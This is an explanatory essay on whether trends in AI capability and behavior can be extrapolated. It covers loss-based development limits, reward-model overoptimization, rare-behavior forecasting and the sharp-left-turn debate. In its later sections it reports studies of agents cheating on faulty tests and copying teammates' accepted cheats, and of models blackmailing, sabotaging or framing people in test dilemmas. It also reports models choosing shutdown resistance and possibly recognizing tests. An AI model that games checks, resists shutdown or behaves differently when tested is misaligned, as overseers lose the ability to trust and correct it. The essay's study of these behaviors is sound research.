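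A forecast by a METR researcher shows how the choice of period matters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a prediction made that January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year, which would give somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra raised the central estimate to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. Doubling every four months would bring the horizon to 40 hours in a year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

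The estimate of 12 hours had a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few tasks that were hard for the models. In January 2026 METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's progress report for February described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. When a model succeeds on nearly all the long tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest of them, so METR has to estimate it by extrapolating the fitted curve. Since 8 May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. In effect it has published a fitted range, much as the NRC does for boiling formulas.

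The task lengths are uncertain too. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that correcting for errors in them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, but rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's logarithmic axis need not mean steady progress by any other measure.

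*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But models did less well on tasks that require judgment, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The older trend came mainly from tasks that a program can score, which suit reinforcement learning because it trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Even if that trend has held for many doublings, using it to predict how well models will choose research projects means extrapolating to a different kind of task.

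Epoch AI, a research organization, has also found faster improvement since 2024 in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. Ivanov (2026) reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the best models gain 16.6 points a year by Epoch's method. The agreement between METR and Epoch is less reassuring than the agreement between water and air in brass tubes, because the two trends share many models and the tests have similar weaknesses. But it does fit what developers were doing, since in 2024 they began using large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering.

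If that caused the faster trend, part of the speed-up may be temporary. Suppose a developer starts by using 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning. It can increase that amount tenfold twice while only doubling its total training compute. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five. Someone who fits a line to the first two years of fast growth can't tell from the line that the next tenfold increase will require so much more compute.

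### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026 a proposal to slow AI development made the relation between loss and ability a practical question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. These losses describe each model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured them on part of its own code that it had kept out of training.

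The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the right token at that loss.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
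| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Small differences in loss per token accumulate. Over 100 tokens, lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the correct passage about ten billion times as probable.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

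Loss has advantages as a limit on development. A developer can forecast it before a large run, and so could know in advance whether the run would break the limit. Loss also falls when training methods improve, and a limit on compute would miss that improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who preferred loss to compute for that reason.

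The last row of the table has much weaker support. A scaling law can predict when a model will reach a loss of 0.69. Pachocki's expectation about what the model will then be able to do also depends on the second step, and no fitted curve connects loss with results in research mathematics. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

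### A sevenfold change of slope

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis published two days after Pachocki's essay, plots the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 published models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

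What this large acceleration implies about the future depends on its cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests a fairly ordinary one. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with far more computing power than it had needed before. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, when the acceleration began, as two years of research coming together. gw did not claim to be certain of this explanation, only that a more dramatic one would have to be more convincing.

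Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. If gw is right, neither line is a good guide, since one covers a stall and the other covers the recovery from it. OpenAI's average from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 was roughly 0.06 a year, at which the same step would take about a year. We can't tell from the 13 points which of these rates to use. Records of how much compute and research went into each model would help much more than a better fit.

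Some of the shape could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a suspicion of this kind, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of held-out code. It also may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would be only 0.859 on the old scale, and a real improvement over GPT-4 would have looked like almost none.

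Ord also raised the possibility that later models have a lower loss on code because developers trained them on more of it. Ivanov's measurements on openly available models suggest that this has little effect. He calculated losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three agreed closely. However, he did not test OpenAI's models, and the losses on individual datasets agreed less well.

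### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three objections to basing a limit on it.

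One limitation of training loss is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has an internal index of ability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces Kaplan's comparisons.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
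| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and the 15.5-point gap between them comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. A limit on loss does even worse with o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is the weaker model but has the lower loss by 0.026, so a rule forbidding any loss below 0.88 would have stopped it and allowed o3.

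The comparison with the Reynolds number also fails here. In the studies that Lourie and colleagues cite, which compared models after pretraining, models with equal loss had equal scores. Those experiments left out reinforcement learning, so they could not show that it mattered.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they arrange training or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives every text containing one a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite however capable it is. A developer wouldn't do anything so obvious, but it could raise its measured loss slightly, with little downside, by finishing pretraining on text unlike the test. Developers had no reason to do this while a high loss was only a disappointing result.

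The third objection is that if an honest limit prevents developers from improving their models by pretraining, they will put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Part of the concern is that a model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them without doing the task properly. The loss data don't help determine how much more dangerous this path would be, which is a matter of judgment.

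Pachocki had already conceded much of the first objection. He wrote in his essay that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, does not reduce the model's perplexity. He had also proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", rather than on loss alone. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. Including other measurements does less to answer Kaplan's second and third objections, because they concern what happens to the measure after developers agree to it.

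### When a measurement becomes a limit

All the data on loss and ability come from developers who wanted the lowest loss their budgets allowed. Low loss was then a good sign of a capable model, because more compute, better data and better methods produced both. A limit on loss gives developers a reason to look for ways to gain ability without lowering the loss, and the old correlation doesn't show how many such ways exist. The Phillips curve failed for much the same reason when governments tried to use it. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in connection with British monetary policy.

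British car makers once did the same thing to an engineering formula. In 1910 the Royal Automobile Club rated an engine's horsepower as D²n/2.5, where D is the cylinder diameter in inches and n is the number of cylinders. This was a reasonable estimate for engines of the time, which were similar in other ways. The government then taxed cars by their rated horsepower, so manufacturers built engines with narrow cylinders and long strokes. An engine with four 2.5-inch cylinders was rated at 10 horsepower whatever its stroke, so lengthening the stroke from 3 inches to 4 let it take in a third more fuel and air at no extra tax. By the 1930s many engines produced two or three times their rated power. The formula left out the stroke, which hardly mattered until the tax gave manufacturers a reason to change it.

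Ivanov estimated how fast ability can grow while loss stays fixed. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear fit of their ECI scores on release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models of the period gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

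Ivanov concludes that if this result also holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years the best models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. He doesn't think this counts against the cap, because a slowdown of that size may be worthwhile or even the right amount.

His estimate is useful because it quantifies Kaplan's first objection, but it describes progress without a cap. Under a cap, developers would move money and researchers from pretraining to later training, which would probably speed up progress at fixed loss. Progress could also be slower, because some developers of open models train them on the answers of stronger models, and there would be fewer of those to copy if every company stopped at the same loss. The release date in the formula is a proxy for all of these effects, as it is in METR's trend. Ivanov is unsure whether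 the estimate would apply to the leading companies, particularly if later training became the only way to improve.

Legislation that relies on the amount of computation in pretraining has a similar weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments in America, Europe and China had largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more capable systems, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when used. Companies made this change without any limit to avoid, and a binding limit would give them another reason to make it.

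### Loss as one measure among several

Better measurement would address much of Kaplan's second objection. Each company currently measures its own models' loss on its own code. An outside evaluator could keep a secret collection of text and run every company's pretrained models on it. The evaluator would divide the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. Ivanov made a similar adjustment. The collection should include several kinds of writing, because Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can reverse a comparison. All of the text should be newer than the models' training data. Kaplan raised the idea of evaluators working inside the companies, who could also notice if someone had arranged the last weeks of pretraining to make the loss look worse.

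Pretraining loss can't measure what a model learns after pretraining, however much the test improves, so a limit also needs measurements of the finished model. Kaplan suggests three: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people are worried about, but they are harder to forecast before a run, and tests of ability become too easy for newer models, as METR's did within months. A developer can predict loss before a run, and no model has yet come near the end of its scale. A company could use loss to decide whether to start a pretraining run, and the other measurements to decide whether to train the resulting model further or release it.

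A limit on loss would also need a margin for later training. On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. If regulators wanted to keep models below 150 and expected later training to add 22 points, they would have to stop pretraining at a loss where a first version scores about 128. This margin comes from one pair of models and the training methods of one period, whereas the tolerance limit for reactor fuel is based on hundreds of tests under the conditions of use. Better training methods would make the margin too small.

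The evaluator would therefore have to keep measuring the relation between loss and ability after the limit took effect. If finished models continued to improve while their pretraining loss stayed just above the limit, the evaluator would have to tighten the limit or rely on the other measurements instead.

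## Regularities in the behavior of language models

Behavioral regularities are repeatable patterns in what language models do, measured without examining the models' internals. Evaluators look for them by testing finished models, in addition to measuring their loss. Some of these patterns bear directly on safety, such as how often a model cheats on a task or gives a user dangerous information. An aircraft designer can use a fatigue curve from tests on small bars without fully understanding how cracks start. A developer would like to use a few thousand test conversations in the same way, to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

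### Optimizing a proxy too far

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is only a proxy for what people want, and pushing it high enough makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model had labeled.

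The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the original model's by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score R follows

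R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was R = d(α − β ln d). With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks when d is 2, at about 150 answers.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

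Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 well. This was a real but modest forecast, because a sixtyfold increase in n extends d by only 30 per cent. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could predict where the peak would be for a new size. But d is useful only within one method. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advised against using d to compare methods.

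They attributed most of the fall to the proxy's errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. The reward model is itself a fitted formula, and optimization pushes the answers outside the range it was fitted to.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the rise by treating the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above the average, and the divergence is roughly ln n, so the gain grows in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence. The paper also proves that the gain cannot exceed roughly a multiple of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy.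 Increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 therefore raises the limit by only about a quarter. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the paper's formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

The shape of the fall is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the logarithmic formula from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic in d fits about as well. If both formulas have a peak value of 1 at d = 2, the logarithmic one gives 0.61 at d = 4 and the quadratic one gives zero.

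A developer can use these curves to decide when to stop optimizing, which mostly requires knowing their shape near the peak. The curves are much weaker evidence about a heavily optimized model. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the laws might not hold for models that could. The gold scores also came from another model, so the experiments don't measure the gap between that model's scores and what people want.

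### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Before a release, a developer may test a model on a thousand queries, but users may then send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what the larger number would bring out. They used extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. The method has four steps:

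- For each test query, estimate the probability p that one answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that seems harmless when tried once may still have a p of one in 10,000.
- Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
- Take the ten highest scores. The theory suggests that near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line. Fit that line to the ten points.
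- Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. This gives the p of the worst query among them.

In effect, the logarithm of the worst p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. In the example below, it shrinks by a third each time. The first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts.

| Queries | log₁₀ of the worst p | Worst p |
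|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, with queries that sought dangerous technical information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries had an average error of a factor of about 250. This is a good reason to fit only the extremes, although a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test.

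Underestimating the risk is the dangerous error. The extreme-value method did this 34 per cent of the time and the simpler method 72 per cent. A reactor designer, by comparison, uses a limit that a fuel rod should fall below only 5 per cent of the time. The forecasts had no such margin, but a developer could add one by requiring the predicted worst p to be, say, a thousand times lower than the acceptable level.

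The total risk that at least one query produces the behavior can be high even when every query has a low chance of doing so. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance, the total risk is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of a factor of about 20.

They also tested the method on ordinary use, asking a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions that gave it different jobs and personalities. Each question had a bad answer, such as resisting being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

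The largest deployments Jones and colleagues could check were a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase, and only the straightness of the line and the theory behind it suggest that the trend would continue that far. Their test queries and later queries also came from the same source, as did those in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which describes a way to estimate each query's risk that takes less computation. That paper reports useful forecasts for unseen queries, but those queries came from the same 309 requests in 25 wordings each, and there were only about twice as many as in the test.

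### Cheating that spreads between agents

An experimenter can sometimes establish what causes a behavior without knowing how it does so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents, language models that use tools and work with little supervision. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it made its program return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

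Most of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its label. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96 per cent of agents copied it, but adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision lowered this to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. These deliberate changes to one variable are the kind that Woodward requires, and are good evidence that both the cheat and its label influence what agents do.

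These results do not explain why models copy cheats. The label may act as permission, or the cheat may supply a method that passes where every honest attempt has failed. The effect of the label supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Both are probably partly right, but they suggest different remedies. Stricter acceptance tests would remove the permission, while removing the method would require deleting rejected code from the record.

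The size of the effect also varies a lot between models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high first figure for luna may be because agents were told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, adding that statement alone raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Even if the runs were independent, its true rate could be as high as 3.5 per cent. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

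The effect didn't carry over reliably between tasks either. Agents cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, and 32 per cent of the time if they hadn't. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds, but on the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Nobody could have predicted that from the first problem, and an evaluator who had tried only the second would have concluded the networks were safe.

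### Training on cases like the test

A developer who trains a model to stop a bad behavior needs to know whether any improvement extends beyond the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic by comparing several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Their test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

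| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are equally good on the test, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits covering a wider range of behavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior on these audits. The advice training gave the best overall result, although it was less like the test and used far fewer tokens. Busemeyer and Wang made the same kind of check with gambles, and in both cases it reversed the conclusion that an analyst would have drawn from the fitted range.

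Training a model on the test can therefore make the test results misleading. It lowers the measured rate while much of the problem remains, and the developer loses a way of detecting it. The Comet's test section was similarly misleading because overloads made it last longer than the aircraft it represented.

Kutasov and colleagues think that the advice training worked because it taught reasons as well as actions. In support, they found that misbehavior was 19 per cent when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. They acknowledge that they have no complete mechanism for their results and no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. The training may instead have made the model more likely to recognize an ethical test. The better audit results don't rule this out, because an audit is also a test.

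### Average scores and lower bounds

Pressure vessel designers use a curve well below the average of the fatigue tests, but developers usually report a language model's average score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how much an average can hide. They gave 18 models 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. Most people would find the questions easy. One example asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them.

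The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when Kelly and colleagues counted a family of variants as correct only if a model got every variant right on every repeated try. Their scores on this measure ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent, so the most reliable of the five failed at least once in about 10 families and the least reliable in about 27. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between what it got right at least once and what it got right every time was 80 percentage points.

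The stricter score is more useful to anyone who has to rely on a model, but it isn't a tolerance limit. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the score doesn't estimate the failure rate on questions that users actually ask. For that, an evaluator needs a random sample of such questions. If 59 random trials all succeed, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of such trials would. Reactor regulators use this standard, but it would allow 50 million failures in a billion queries. To show directly that the failure rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. Developers therefore have a strong reason to extrapolate from smaller tests, as Jones and colleagues do, but their estimates then depend on the shape of the tail.

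### How models differ from materials

A fatigue curve for a grade of steel stays useful for decades because mills keep making the same steel. Each new language model is more like a new alloy. The three OpenAI models in the table above responded to one accepted cheat at rates from 58 to 96 per cent, so a developer can't safely use one model's constants for the next. But models are easier to test than metals. A fatigue test destroys the bar, and the next bar is slightly different, whereas a developer can run thousands of tests on an exact copy of the model that users will get. This makes it practical to retest every model and removes the scatter between specimens, though not the scatter between inputs.

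People also choose the inputs. Someone trying to misuse a model will keep changing a request until it works, whereas the gusts and waves that hit a structure don't depend on where its weakest weld is. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries at random and did not adapt them to the model's answers. A query that turns up once in 100,000 such draws is rare, but a determined person might find it in an afternoon and publish it, and then many people would use it. The extreme-value forecast is a reasonable estimate for ordinary users but probably too low for attackers.

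Finally, a model, unlike steel, may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the models could not have remembered those scenarios, but they could still have recognized the style. In one scenario, the model also misbehaved more when the text gave the AI a name other than Claude, and an engineer listing the relevant variables would probably not have included the AI's name.

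### Steinhardt, Soares and stronger models

If future models are much more capable, applying even careful measurements of today's models to them is extrapolation. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far, even across sudden changes in what models can do. His best example was adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network fail. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as he knew, they had affected every kind of network since. The main partial remedy, training on such examples, had also stayed the same. Another regularity was that pretraining on more data reduces the number of examples a model needs to learn a new task. As this trend continued, it led to models that need only a handful.

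Steinhardt also pointed to biology. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria, and much of what they learned about genes also held for humans. He conceded that someone has to work out which generalization is right, and that the mechanism behind it is often obvious only in hindsight. But the biologists already knew a great deal about humans, whereas someone who had seen only bacteria might have inferred that humans also reproduce by dividing in two.

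His most important claim for safety was that a capable network in an unfamiliar situation will behave in one of a fairly small number of plausible ways. Doing what people actually want would be one of them, so selecting that behavior should take little extra information. He accepted that supervising a deceptive model's outputs might not provide this information, but hoped that tools for examining its internal workings would.

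In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted a "sharp left turn", when a system starts to work well far outside its training but the good behavior it learned in training doesn't carry over. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that spread our ancestors' genes, such as hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than making reproduction their goal. Soares argued that training pushes a system strongly towards competence, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, but that nothing pushes its goals as strongly towards the ones its developers intended.

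In engineering terms, Soares was predicting a regime boundary that earlier measurements would not reveal, like the one in the drag on a sphere. He said in advance that he expected scores on tests of good behavior to improve before the turn and to give false reassurance. He admitted that this makes the prediction hard to test. He named some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence and, possibly, seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without the turn.

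The evidence since 2022 gives each of them some support. The over-optimization law has held for several generations of models, and Aouad and colleagues have derived part of it, much as Steinhardt would have expected. The effects of the advice training carried over from conversations to dilemmas in which the model acts for itself, and the benefit of separate training on documents about Anthropic's principles persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models have also become far more capable. The results that Kelly and colleagues list include formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics. Over the same period, Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than Opus 4 on Anthropic's measurements of good behavior.

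However, training on test-like dilemmas produced the kind of narrow good behavior that Soares described. Vaid's agents mostly followed a rule when alone and broke it when a teammate's cheat had been accepted, with no jump in ability. Soares's central claim is that good behavior fails because capability has increased, and neither result shows this. But if small changes in circumstances can undo good behavior, a developer has little basis for assuming that it will survive a much larger change.

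*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, compares Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI and how much it will act on its own, and mostly favors the pessimistic side. If that explanation is right, the amount of supervision belongs on the list of variables, and a claim based on closely supervised models would not extend to models that work alone. Evaluators can vary the amount of supervision when they test present models.
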